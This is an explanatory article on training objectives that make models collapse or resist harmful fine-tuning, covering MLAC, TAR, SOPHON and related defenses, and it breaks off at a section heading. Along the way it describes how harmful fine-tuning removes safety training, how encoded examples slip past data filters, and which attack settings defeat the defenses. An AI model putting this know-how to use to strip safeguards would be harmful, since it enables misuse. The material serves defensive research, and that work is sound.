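# Training objectives that make a model collapse when it is fine-tuned for a forbidden task

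## Fine-tuning, misuse and what it means for a model to collapse

A self-destructing model is a neural network that its developer has altered before release so that it becomes useless if anyone later trains it for a forbidden task. The forbidden task can be narrow, such as inferring a person's gender from a short biography, or as broad as giving harmful answers to any question. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues introduced the idea in *Self-Destructing Models* (2022). They observed that the usual safeguards do little once a model's files are in circulation. People can ignore a licence, and users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. A protection that survives copying has to be built into the numbers that make up the model.

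### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations, and its weights are the numbers that determine what those operations do to an input. A large language model has billions of weights. To train the network, a developer needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Language models use the same loss, with the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the correct class.

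The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each weight, and each entry gives the steepness with which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of all the weights, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Each update is called a training step and is usually computed on a small batch of examples. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. In practice, developers use refinements of this rule called optimizers, the most familiar of which is Adam.

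Pre-training starts from random weights and uses a very large dataset. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure from the resulting weights, on far less data, for a new task. This gives it a large head start over training from random weights. In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The classifier reached 59.5% accuracy after five epochs and 62.7% after twenty when it started from random weights, compared with 78.5% and 84.8% at the same points when it started from a network pre-trained on other pictures.

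The head start also helps people with bad intentions, because a pre-trained model can learn a task from a handful of examples and with less computing. Henderson and colleagues therefore want adapting the model to the forbidden task to take so much data and computing "that an adversary would rather start from scratch". Deng and colleagues use the same standard and point out that no defense can do better, since an attacker with enough data can always discard the released weights and start from random ones. That is realistic for a small image classifier but mostly not for a capable language model. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which sets out conditions for defenses of this kind, relies on regulation of computing power to stop attackers who could afford to start from scratch.

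### Who does the training

Researchers work with two pictures of the attacker, and a result obtained under one does not automatically hold under the other.

In the open-weight setting, the attacker has downloaded the model, so the developer cannot see the fine-tuning or intervene. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assume in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that the attacker has unrestricted access to the weights but a limited budget, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning. The attacker can choose the data, learning rate, optimizer and batch size within that budget, try again after a failure, and even change the loss or the architecture.

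In the other scenario, the model stays on the provider's servers. Companies such as OpenAI sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads a dataset, and the provider trains the model on it and hosts the result. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) write in their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* that the customer controls the data but not the training procedure, and that the provider can also filter the data. Filters help, but attackers have encoded harmful examples so that filters don't recognize them. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 in fees were enough to undo the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

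Huang and colleagues consider harmful fine-tuning to be more often accidental than deliberate. Someone collects a dataset, fails to notice that part of it is harmful, and uploads all of it. This matters for a defense that works by ruining the model, because it may ruin the model of a paying customer who meant no harm.

A defense that the developer builds in before release can serve both when a provider offers fine-tuning as a service and when an attacker holds the weights. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tests its defense in both settings. Tests differ in severity, however. *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assumes the service setting and fine-tunes at a learning rate of 0.00001 by default. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who holds the weights, and they vary the rate from 0.00002 to 0.0002. A defense that holds at a provider's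 low learning rate could still fail at a higher rate that no provider would choose.

### Task collapse and general collapse

"Collapse" can mean two outcomes. In task collapse, the model's performance on the forbidden task stays near chance despite fine-tuning, though the attacker may still have a model that does other things well. Henderson et al. and Deng et al. aim for this outcome. It is easy to recognize in a classifier because chance accuracy has a definite value, such as 10% for ten equally common classes.

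In general collapse, harmful fine-tuning ruins the model's abilities on all tasks. Wang and colleagues aim for this, as do Yi and colleagues, who want the collapsed model to answer every prompt with the same word over and over. They justify this by pointing to what they call general adaptability. A language model that has lost some particular harmful knowledge can still read, reason and learn from examples, and harmful fine-tuning uses these abilities to restore the knowledge. They argue that a model without these abilities could not be retrained in this way.

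Collapse makes a false alarm more harmful. The trap has to distinguish harmful updates from legitimate ones, but the boundary is not always clear. Huang and colleagues review several studies in which fine-tuning on entirely harmless data also eroded a model's safety training.

General collapse also needs a different measurement. An open-ended answer has no chance level, so researchers have a second model rate each answer as harmful or not, and average the ratings into a harmfulness score. A high score alone does not prove that the attack worked, since a broken model can produce useless text that the rater marks as harmful. A low score can come from a working model that refuses or from a broken model that produces nonsense. Wang and colleagues therefore add a zero-shot score, which is the model's average accuracy on general benchmarks without training for them. They count an attack as successful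 only if the harmfulness score exceeds 10% while the zero-shot score stays above 30%.

### What a defense has to achieve

A successful defense must meet three requirements: the forbidden task must fail after fine-tuning, the model must still perform the original task it was built for, and honest fine-tuning for other purposes must still work. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) includes all three in its definition of the goal. The first is trivial to meet on its own. Tamirisa and colleagues note that overwriting the weights with random noise would resist tampering very well but leave nothing worth releasing.

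*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* uses the term "resistance" for a model's failure at the forbidden task, and distinguishes strong resistance from weak. Under strong resistance, the model's harmfulness never rises above a threshold the defender sets, however many steps the attacker takes. Under weak resistance, it eventually does, but the defender tries to make this take more steps than the attacker's budget allows. Resistance must also extend to harmful examples the defender never saw, because attackers will use their own data.

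The same authors use "stability" to mean that the model can still do its original task, and "trainability" to mean that it can still be fine-tuned for harmless purposes. They treat trainability as optional because a model without it is still protected. But they argue for it because a defense that also blocks harmless training will give many people with no bad intentions a reason to break it, and their methods will then be available to everyone. In earlier work, Henderson and colleagues concentrated on keeping the model's predictions good on its original task and left preserving fine-tuning in general to future research.

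### Why a bad score at release is not enough

Several methods work roughly by training the model to do badly on the forbidden task before it is released, but a short period of fine-tuning undoes the effect of many of them. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier treated with one such method, non-transferable learning, and its accuracy on the forbidden images rose from 10.3% to 72.5% in five epochs.

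Language models show the same pattern. Yi and colleagues took Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, and applied two defenses that try to make it unlearn harmful material. Negative preference optimization trains the model away from harmful answers, and RepNoise pushes its internal representation of harmful text toward random noise. The team then fine-tuned each version on 500 harmful examples and tested it on 500 prompts it had not seen. Both defenses helped at first, but after about 400 steps the protected models had caught up with the unprotected one in harmfulness. This comparison calls for some caution because Yi and colleagues ran it to motivate their own method. However, Tamirisa and colleagues, who also had a rival method to present, had already found that RepNoise was not robust to other attacks.

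A high loss on the forbidden task at release means that the model does the task badly, but it gives no information about how steeply the loss changes as the weights change. Nguyen and colleagues show that if an attacker takes one small step of length $\rho$ in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, the loss falls by about $\rho$ times the length of the gradient. A model with a high loss and a large gradient therefore improves quickly at the forbidden task. A model whose gradient is small across a wide range of weights hardly improves at first, even if its initial loss is no higher.

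Nguyen and colleagues cite studies of models' internal workings which suggest that unlearning often hides knowledge, or blocks access to it, but leaves it in the weights. If so, an attacker can restore access to the knowledge without teaching it to the model again, which would explain why recovery takes so few steps.

### Scoring the model after the attack

The remedy is to judge the weights by what they become once an attacker has finished with them. This gives an optimization problem with two levels. On the inner level an attacker starts from the released weights and trains to lower the loss on the forbidden task. On the outer level the defender chooses the released weights so that the original task goes well and the attacker's result is poor. With small differences in notation, Deng and colleagues write it like this:

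$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{orig}}(\theta)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A}\big[L_{\text{forb}}(a(\theta))\big]$$

The first term is the loss on the original task at release. In the second, $a$ is an attack, a procedure that takes in weights and returns them after training; $A$ is the range of attacks the defender prepares for, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. Because of the minus sign, a high loss for the attacker counts as a gain for the defender, and $\lambda$ sets how much that gain matters relative to the original task. For general collapse, Yi and colleagues replace the second term with a loss that is low when the model can no longer produce ordinary language after a harmful update. SEAM, the method of Wang and colleagues, aims for the same result by making the gradients of harmful and ordinary data oppose each other.

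This formula has no term that rewards weights from which a harmless task is still easy to learn, so researchers have to check afterwards whether the third demand is met.

The second term is hard to compute because $a(\theta)$ is the outcome of a whole training run, and no equation gives it directly. The defender therefore simulates the attacker's fine-tuning. The defender copies the current weights, trains the copy on forbidden data for some number of steps, and measures how well it does on further forbidden examples. The defender then adjusts the original weights so that the next copy, trained the same way, will do worse. After one or more steps on the original task to repair any damage there, the process repeats. The number of simulated steps varies widely. Yi and colleagues use one, while Deng and colleagues use up to 50.

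The technique comes from meta-learning, the study of how to train models that learn new tasks quickly. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, wanted weights from which one or a few steps would be enough for a new task. Their method, known as MAML, minimizes

$$\sum_i L_i\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i(\theta)\big)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on task $i$ and $\alpha$ the learning rate of the simulated step. This is the defender's second term with a one-step attack and the sign reversed. Henderson and colleagues, among them Chelsea Finn, the first author of the MAML paper, acknowledge the debt openly: earlier work used the method to speed learning up, and they use it to prevent learning.

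Because the defenses use the same idea, they also have to calculate how a change in the original weights affects the copy. This means differentiating through the training steps, that is, taking a gradient of a gradient, which requires a lot of computation for a large model. Finn and colleagues also tried a first-order version that drops this extra calculation, and Deng and colleagues use the same shortcut.

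Tamirisa and colleagues tried reversing the sign of the simulated attacker's loss, training a language model to maximize the attacker's cross-entropy. The model learned to make the loss explode during the attacker's first few steps, but the loss stayed low at later steps, so the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding high entropy, meaning predictions spread evenly over many possible tokens, worked better. With that loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any point in its run.

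Another difference from meta-learning, which is harder to remove, is that an attacker has good reason to avoid the fine-tuning procedure simulated in training. The user of a MAML model wants it to learn and can fine-tune it the way its developers did in their simulations. An attacker may instead use a higher learning rate, another optimizer or ten times as many steps. The simulation covers only the attacks that the defender included in $A$, and experiments are needed to determine whether the model also resists others.

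## The first proposal for self-destructing models

The name "self-destructing models" dates from 2022, when Henderson and four colleagues at Stanford University presented a short paper at a workshop of ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They took the name from mechanisms that stop an adversary from putting a tool to harmful use, and they called their procedure task blocking. A longer version of the paper appeared in 2023 at a conference on AI, ethics and society.

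### Raising the attacker's costs

The policy argument starts from the premise that fine-tuning had made misuse easy. Henderson and colleagues imagined a government adapting a language model to identify dissidents, and a criminal adapting a drug discovery model to design neurotoxins. The policy tools of the time, such as export controls, licences and keeping models behind a provider's interface, all restricted access. They do little to stop someone who already has the weights and needs only a small dataset to adapt the model.

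A self-destructing model would make such restrictions effective against attackers again. If adapting the model takes as much data and computing as building one from scratch, limits on data and computing also limit misuse. The Stanford team therefore proposed the idea as a complement to access controls and a way to ease the conflict between openness and safety. Henderson later extended the argument to models that stay on a provider's servers. In Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), he wrote that a closed model whose provider sells fine-tuning has a risk profile closer to that of an open one.

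The workshop paper divides the attacker's costs into data and computing. For data, the quantity of interest is the head start that the released weights $\theta$ give on a small set of examples:

$$E^{n}_{\text{data}}(\theta)=M\big(f^{*}(\theta,D_n)\big)-M\big(f^{*}(\theta_r,D_n)\big)$$

Here $D_n$ is a set of $n$ examples of the forbidden task, $\theta_r$ is a set of random weights, $f^{*}$ is the best fine-tuning procedure the attacker can find for each starting point, and $M$ measures performance, where higher is better. An ordinary pre-trained model has a positive head start, while an ideal self-destructing model has a head start of zero or less when averaged over different values of $n$.

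This measure isn't useful when examples are easy to get in large numbers, because even a model that starts from random weights will eventually learn the task. Pre-training still saves computing in that case, so the second measure is how much less computing an attacker needs to reach a fixed level of performance from the pre-trained model than from random weights. The team defined both measures but tested only the first.

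Either way, the developer must name the forbidden task in advance and have examples of it. Henderson and colleagues likened this to red teaming, in which defenders act as attackers to find weaknesses. They left it to each developer to decide which uses to forbid.

### How meta-learned adversarial censoring works

The algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), works on a classifier with two parts. A large body turns text into a list of numbers, called features, and a small final layer, called the head, turns the features into class probabilities. An attacker who wants to predict something new has to attach a new head, so MLAC trains its own, called the adversarial head, along with the simulated attacker's learning rate.

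Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The defender picks a fine-tuning procedure from a prepared set and draws batches of data for both tasks.
2. In the inner loop, the defender copies the body, attaches the adversarial head and fine-tunes both on the forbidden task for $K$ steps.
3. The defender scores the copy after every one of those steps on a separate batch of forbidden examples, which gives the losses $\ell^{1}_{\text{forb}},\dots,\ell^{K}_{\text{forb}}$. The defender also measures the loss on the original task, $\ell_{\text{orig}}$, using the body that has not gone through the simulated attack.
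4. In the outer update, the defender changes the original body so that the original task goes better and the simulated attack goes worse:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\ell_{\text{orig}}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^{\,k}_{\text{forb}}\Big)$$

5. The defender updates the adversarial head and its learning rate in the opposite direction, so that the next simulated attack is stronger.
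6. Finally, the defender updates the head for the original task.

The fourth step is the two-level objective from the previous section with $\lambda$ set to 1. The fifth step improves the simulated attacker along with the defense. Without this step, the defender could get a high loss on the forbidden task merely because the simulated attacker had a bad head or learning rate, which a real attacker would soon correct.

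Maximizing the loss can leave a model useful to an attacker when the forbidden task has only two classes. The loss is highest when the model is confidently wrong about every example, and an attacker can correct such a model by swapping the labels. MLAC prevents this by calibrating the outputs after each simulated step. It multiplies them by a small matrix chosen to make the forbidden loss as low as possible. The matrix's entries lie between −1 and 1, and the negative ones allow it to undo a label swap.

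The calibration also limits the average loss the defender can achieve to $\ln 2$, about 0.69, because a matrix of zeros is always permitted and gives each class a probability of one half. The defender reaches this limit only if no permitted matrix can predict the class from the outputs better than chance.

With $K = 0$ and no calibration, MLAC reduces to adversarial censoring, which Edwards and Storkey proposed in 2015. That method also trains a head to find the forbidden information and changes the body so that the head fails, but it does not simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the body as well. It was therefore the natural baseline for testing whether the simulation is worthwhile.

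### The experiment on biographies

Henderson and colleagues ran the test on Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender. Predicting the profession was the original task, and predicting the gender was the forbidden one. On the original biographies, a network with random weights learned to predict gender with over 90% accuracy from only ten examples, so pre-training gave hardly any advantage. The team therefore replaced all the pronouns with "they" or "their".

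The model was BERT-tiny, a miniature version of Google's text-reading model BERT. The team chose it to save computing, and it is more than a thousand times smaller than the language models in later work on these defenses. Its accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the design of the attack is still sound.

After 50,000 rounds of MLAC, the team tested the model by trying to fine-tune it for the forbidden task, as an attacker would. The simulated attacker had 20, 50, 100 or 200 labelled biographies and 50 attempts. A search program chose the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and which layers to leave unchanged. The attacker could pick the best attempt using the whole evaluation set, which a real attacker with 200 examples would not have. The team ran the search six times with different samples of the data.

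At all four sizes, the MLAC model reached almost the same accuracy as a network that started from random weights. Adversarial censoring seemed to have no effect on the attacker's results. The team plotted the accuracies on a scale from about 55% to 80%, so the advantage that MLAC removed was at most about 25 percentage points.

A comparison of zero, four and sixteen simulated steps supports using an inner loop. Sixteen steps were enough for near-random results, even though the real attacker could take up to 1,000. This is some evidence that a short simulation can protect against a much longer attack, at least when the attacker's data comes from the same collection as the defender's. The calibration helped only slightly on average.

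The blocked model did well on the profession task, outperforming an ordinary BERT-tiny that had learned it from a few examples. "Self-Destructing Models" notes that this was expected, because MLAC trains on that task. The paper leaves prefix tuning and adapter layers to future work. An attacker could use either method, and both train a small added component instead of the whole model.

### A poor starting point

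The model in this experiment gives an attacker a poor starting point for one task. Henderson similarly wrote in an article for Stanford HAI that the attacked model behaved much like a randomly initialized one and gave the attacker little advantage over starting from scratch. The model does not destroy itself in the ordinary sense. MLAC has no term that penalizes the model's ability at the original task after an attack, and the team did not report how well the attacked model classified professions.

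That comparison is with a randomly initialized network trained on the same examples, not with random guessing. A blocked model can therefore still learn some of the forbidden task, and would probably learn more as the attacker finds more data. For future work, the 2022 paper suggests an idea closer to the name, which is to hide changes in the network's architecture that act as self-destruct triggers.

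A poor starting point gives more protection when training a new model from scratch takes more resources. Training a fresh BERT-tiny on 200 biographies takes very little compute, so the attacker in this experiment lost accuracy but could still easily start over. The policy argument needs a forbidden task for which starting over takes substantial resources, and the experiment did not include one.

### Later criticism and a test on a language model

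Wang and colleagues, whose method SEAM aims for general collapse, later argued that models of this kind remain vulnerable to large learning rates and large amounts of harmful data. They attribute this to the earlier method not linking harmful and harmless training. But they did not test MLAC, because they regard TAR, a defense by Tamirisa and colleagues, as its improved version for language models.

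The criticism about data is hard to dispute, and the Stanford team had more or less conceded it in advance. Their definition allows that even a model with random weights will learn the task given plentiful data, and they tested with no more than 200 examples. Their limited evidence on learning rates points mildly against the criticism, since their attacker could search for the best rate and still gained almost nothing. But that test used a very small model and very little data, so it doesn't show how a large model would behave.

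Tamirisa and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they adapted MLAC to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, as a baseline for TAR. Their version, MLAC-AR, raises the simulated attacker's cross-entropy, as the original does. Because training diverged under many settings, they capped the loss at the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 11.8 for this model. This is the loss of a model that considers every token equally likely, just as the ceiling of $\ln 2$ in the two-class version is the loss of a model that considers both classes equally likely.

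The forbidden material was expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Tamirisa and colleagues measured it with multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions. They attacked each model in 24 to 26 ways, usually for 500 steps, and averaged the results. All values are percentages of correct answers.

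| Forbidden topic | Model | General knowledge before attack | Forbidden topic before attack | Forbidden topic after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | No defense | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Biology | MLAC-AR | 49.1 | 31.2 | 50.6 |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | No defense | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Chemistry | MLAC-AR | 47.8 | 29.9 | 33.6 |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
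| Cybersecurity | No defense | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Cybersecurity | MLAC-AR | 36.0 | 26.6 | 35.1 |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

The attacks recovered about half of the accuracy that MLAC-AR had removed in biology, but only a few points in chemistry. The damage to general knowledge is at least as serious a problem. The cybersecurity version's general knowledge score fell from 68.2% to 36.0% before any attack, so it may do badly on cybersecurity questions because it does badly on most questions.

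These results are consistent with the complaint about data, since the attackers trained on thousands of texts, but the averages don't isolate the effect of the amount of data. They also provide little evidence about large learning rates, because the highest rate in these attacks was 0.00004, a fifth of the highest that Wang and colleagues used against their own method. MLAC-AR is also an adaptation that another team made to compare with its own method, and the original authors might have tuned it differently.

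### What later methods kept

TAR keeps MLAC's simulated attacks, but Tamirisa and colleagues replace the negated cross-entropy with their reward for high entropy. Each simulated attack lasts 64 steps, and each topic has six prepared attackers with different datasets and learning rates. They apply an ordinary safeguard before the simulations begin, and add a term that keeps the model's internal representations of harmless text close to what they were. For an eight-billion-weight model, they use a first-order approximation of the gradient, like the one in the MAML paper.

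TAR resisted the attacks better than MLAC-AR on all three topics, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by 10.6 points on average. Its resistance was inconsistent when attackers trained only a small set of added weights or used learning rates outside the range in the simulations.

Tamirisa and colleagues also describe SOPHON, by Deng and colleagues, as extending the Stanford approach to small image classifiers and diffusion models. SOPHON, too, replaces the negated cross-entropy with other losses.

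## SOPHON's losses for image classifiers

Deng and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Ant Group, presented SOPHON at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The name comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which aliens build a supercomputer called a sophon to sabotage science on Earth. SOPHON aims to make a model's performance collapse when it is fine-tuned on the forbidden pictures, with little loss of performance on its original task.

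Like MLAC, SOPHON trains the released weights against simulated attackers. It relies on a variety of attackers rather than training an adversarial head to make them stronger. It also scores the attackers with losses that the defender can minimize, which makes the defender's training much more stable.

### Suppression and repair

The defender starts from a trained classifier and alternates between two loops, 800 times each by default. The suppression loop makes simulated fine-tuning go worse, and the repair loop is ordinary training on the original task.

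A suppression loop has five steps:

1. The defender draws a fine-tuning setup at random. The learning rate is 0.000001, 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.01, and the batch size is 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250. The simulated attacker either keeps the whole network or replaces its last layer with random weights.
2. The defender copies the current weights and trains the copy on forbidden pictures for 50 steps, using Adam and updating every layer.
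3. After each of the 50 steps, the defender scores the copy on a separate batch of forbidden pictures.
4. The defender does the same for other setups, one on each of three graphics processors, and adds up all the scores.
5. The defender takes a single Adam step on the original weights to make the total worse for the attacker.

The total score is

$$L_{\text{sup}}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_{i,k}\;\ell\big(\theta_{i,k}\big)$$

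where $\theta_{i,k}$ is the copy that attacker $i$ has after $k$ steps, $\ell$ is the loss that scores it, and $\gamma_{i,k}$ is a weight for that score. $N$ is the number of simulated attackers and $K$ is 50. The repair loop then draws a batch of original pictures and takes one Adam step to lower the ordinary cross-entropy on them.

Because the sum includes every step, the defender gets little credit for a copy that performs poorly after 50 steps but well after ten. Deng and colleagues chose 50 steps as enough to represent completed fine-tuning. That is a generous assumption, since the attacks in their main test run for 5,000 steps.

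The simulation also takes a lot of compute. With three attackers per loop, the default settings require 120,000 simulated steps to make 800 suppression updates to the released weights.

### Leaving out the second derivatives

To take the fifth step, the defender needs to know how a small change in the original weights would change the score of each copy. Suppose that the simulated attacker takes just one step of plain gradient descent, with learning rate $a$, on a loss $R$. The copy is then $\theta_1=\theta-a\nabla R(\theta)$, and by the chain rule

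$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_1)=\big(I-a\,H(\theta)\big)\,\nabla\ell(\theta_1)$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how the attacker's gradient changes as the starting weights change. After 50 steps, the product contains 50 such brackets. The defender can multiply by each Hessian without writing it out in full, but doing this 50 times still takes a lot of memory and computation.

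The first-order approximation, which Finn and colleagues had already tried for meta-learning, replaces every bracket with $I$. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{sup}}\approx\sum_{i,k}\gamma_{i,k}\,\nabla\ell(\theta_{i,k})$$

The defender computes an ordinary gradient at each copy, adds the gradients up and uses the sum to update the original weights. In effect, the defender assumes that a small change to the original weights changes every later copy by the same amount.

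That assumption is good when the copy's weights have hardly changed. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so 50 steps at a rate of 0.000001 leave the copy almost where it started. At 0.01, the same 50 steps can change a weight by about 0.5, which is a lot in a trained network, and the approximation becomes crude. It also drops the terms that describe how the starting point affects the attacker's path, the effect the defender would most like to control. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut may make the algorithm less accurate and leave a better approximation to future work. They don't report how much accuracy is lost.

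### Why maximizing cross-entropy diverges

It remains to choose the loss $\ell$. The natural idea is to maximize the attacker's cross-entropy, as MLAC does. To see what goes wrong, it helps to look at the last stage of a classifier, which produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_C$ into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

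Let $c$ be the correct class. Cross-entropy and its gradient are

$$L_{\text{CE}}=-\log p_c=-z_c+\log\sum_j e^{z_j},\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_i}=p_i-y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. On the correct logit the gradient has size $1-p_c$. This suits ordinary training, because the push on the logits fades as the model becomes right.

A defender who maximizes cross-entropy follows the same gradient in the opposite direction, and the gradient grows as the model becomes more wrong. The loss also has no upper bound. Once $p_c$, the probability of the correct class, is tiny, lowering the correct logit by another unit adds about one unit to the loss, however low the logit already is. Eventually the computer rounds $p_c$ to zero, and its logarithm is no longer finite.

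### Two losses with a floor

Inverse cross-entropy (ICE) penalizes the model for giving probability to the correct class:

$$L_{\text{ICE}}=-\log(1-p_c)=\log\sum_j e^{z_j}-\log\sum_{j\neq c}e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating the two logarithms separately gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{ICE}}}{\partial z_c}=p_c,\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{ICE}}}{\partial z_i}=p_i-\frac{p_i}{1-p_c}=-\frac{p_i\,p_c}{1-p_c}\quad(i\neq c)$$

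Both parts approach zero as $p_c$ does. The loss itself cannot fall below zero, so the defender now has a finite target when minimizing it.

KL divergence from uniform (KLU) measures how far the predictions are from giving every class the same probability:

$$L_{\text{KLU}}=-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j}\log(C\,p_j)=-\log C-\frac{1}{C}\sum_j z_j+\log\sum_j e^{z_j},\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{KLU}}}{\partial z_i}=p_i-\frac{1}{C}$$

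It is zero when every $p_j$ equals $1/C$, and the gradient vanishes there.

The table shows the gradient on the correct logit for a ten-class classifier at four values of the correct class's probability. It shows only the gradient's size for cross-entropy and ICE, but both its size and sign for KLU.

| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | ICE | KLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
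| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.09 |

A defender wants to move down this table. With cross-entropy, the push is weakest at the start, when the model is still good at the forbidden task, and strongest once it is already useless. With ICE the push starts strong and fades away. KLU's push also starts strong, reaches zero at 0.1 and then changes sign, so if a step overshoots to 0.01, the next one raises the probability again. (At 0.1 KLU has fully settled only if the other nine classes are at 0.1 too.)

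Deng and colleagues base their case for the two losses on these shrinking gradients. The argument applies most directly to plain gradient descent, where a smaller gradient means a smaller step. Deng and colleagues train with Adam, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size and so partly cancels the shrinkage. But the second advantage of ICE and KLU, that they have a minimum, doesn't depend on the optimizer. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) emphasize this advantage in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*. They describe both losses as turning a maximization problem into a minimization problem by giving the model a substitute target, and they report that methods of this type always converge better.

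Maximizing cross-entropy was also unstable in experiments. Deng and colleagues show five runs that failed, some because the loss became an invalid number and others because it jumped abruptly and diverged. ICE and KLU both stayed stable for 4,000 iterations, and the team reports using them more than 200 times without instability. The team doesn't report how many cross-entropy runs succeeded, so the failure rate is unknown. But Tamirisa and colleagues had similar trouble with their language-model version of MLAC and had to cap its loss, so the problem is evidently not limited to one team's code.

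### One labeling or all of them

ICE requires the correct class label for each forbidden picture, but KLU requires only the picture. Deng and colleagues infer that the two losses block different tasks. If the forbidden pictures are photographs of faces, ICE with race labels suppresses racial classification and can leave gender recognition intact. KLU flattens the predictions for any face, so it suppresses every classification of faces.

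The inference is plausible, but their experiments don't test whether a model that resists learning one labeling of some pictures can still learn another, because each uses a dataset with a single set of labels. The defender also still needs some labeled examples with KLU. Computing the score doesn't require them, but training the simulated attacker to classify the pictures does.

The choice matters most when the forbidden task has only two classes. The probability of the wrong class is then $1-p_c$, and ICE becomes

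$$L_{\text{ICE}}=-\log(1-p_c)=-\log p_{\text{wrong}}$$

With two classes, ICE is the ordinary cross-entropy on a dataset with the labels swapped. A model that minimizes it perfectly is wrong every time, but swapping its predictions gives the correct labels. MLAC's calibration step guards against such label swaps, but ICE has no equivalent. KLU trains the model toward uniform predictions, and swapping those does not recover the correct labels.

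With ten classes, the correct class may or may not be recoverable from the model's output. A model can achieve a low ICE loss by giving the correct class a distinctly lower probability than the other nine, so the least likely class is the correct one. It can also do so by assigning all the probability to one wrong class, which makes the correct class hard to identify among the remaining nine.

All of the classification tests use ten classes, so they could not produce an inverted two-class model, but some of the results look like a milder version of one. In the tests of learning rates and batch sizes, the protected model's accuracy was 10.0% before the attack and often only about 1% after one epoch. Deng and colleagues don't explain this. A model that scores so far below chance must have some information about the correct class, so the lower score is not a sign of extra protection.

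### The attacker's gradient at the end state

If the defender skipped the simulation and trained the released model directly with ICE or KLU on the forbidden pictures, the model would fail at the task and the defender's gradient would be close to zero. But the attacker's gradient would still be large. The attacker minimizes cross-entropy, whose gradient with respect to the correct logit has size $1-p_c$. This is close to its maximum of 1 at ICE's minimum, and it is 0.9 at KLU's minimum with ten classes.

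An attacker changes weights, however, and can change the logits only through them. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{CE}}=\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,\nabla_\theta z_i$$

The first factor is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. The second is how the logits change with the weights, which ICE and KLU don't control directly. For the protected model to resist fine-tuning, the second factor must stay small for many steps, or keep pointing in directions that don't improve performance on the forbidden task. The defender gets feedback on this only from the simulated fine-tuning.

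A theorem from Nguyen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Earlier work, including *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, tries to slow an attacker by raising the condition number of the Hessian, which is the ratio of the loss's sharpest curvature to its gentlest. Nguyen and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much loss the attacker still has to remove after a given number of steps. The bound rises with the condition number but falls with the squared length of the gradient at each step, so a badly conditioned loss guarantees little if the gradients stay large. The proof assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction, which isn't true of deep networks, so the theorem is a guide to what to look for and doesn't measure SOPHON.

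The non-transferable baseline, which doesn't simulate fine-tuning, recovers quickly. This is some direct evidence that the simulation helps, though the baseline also uses different losses from SOPHON. A better test of the simulation would be to train one model with ICE alone and another with ICE and the simulation, then attack both, but the paper doesn't report this experiment.

### From ImageNette to CIFAR-10

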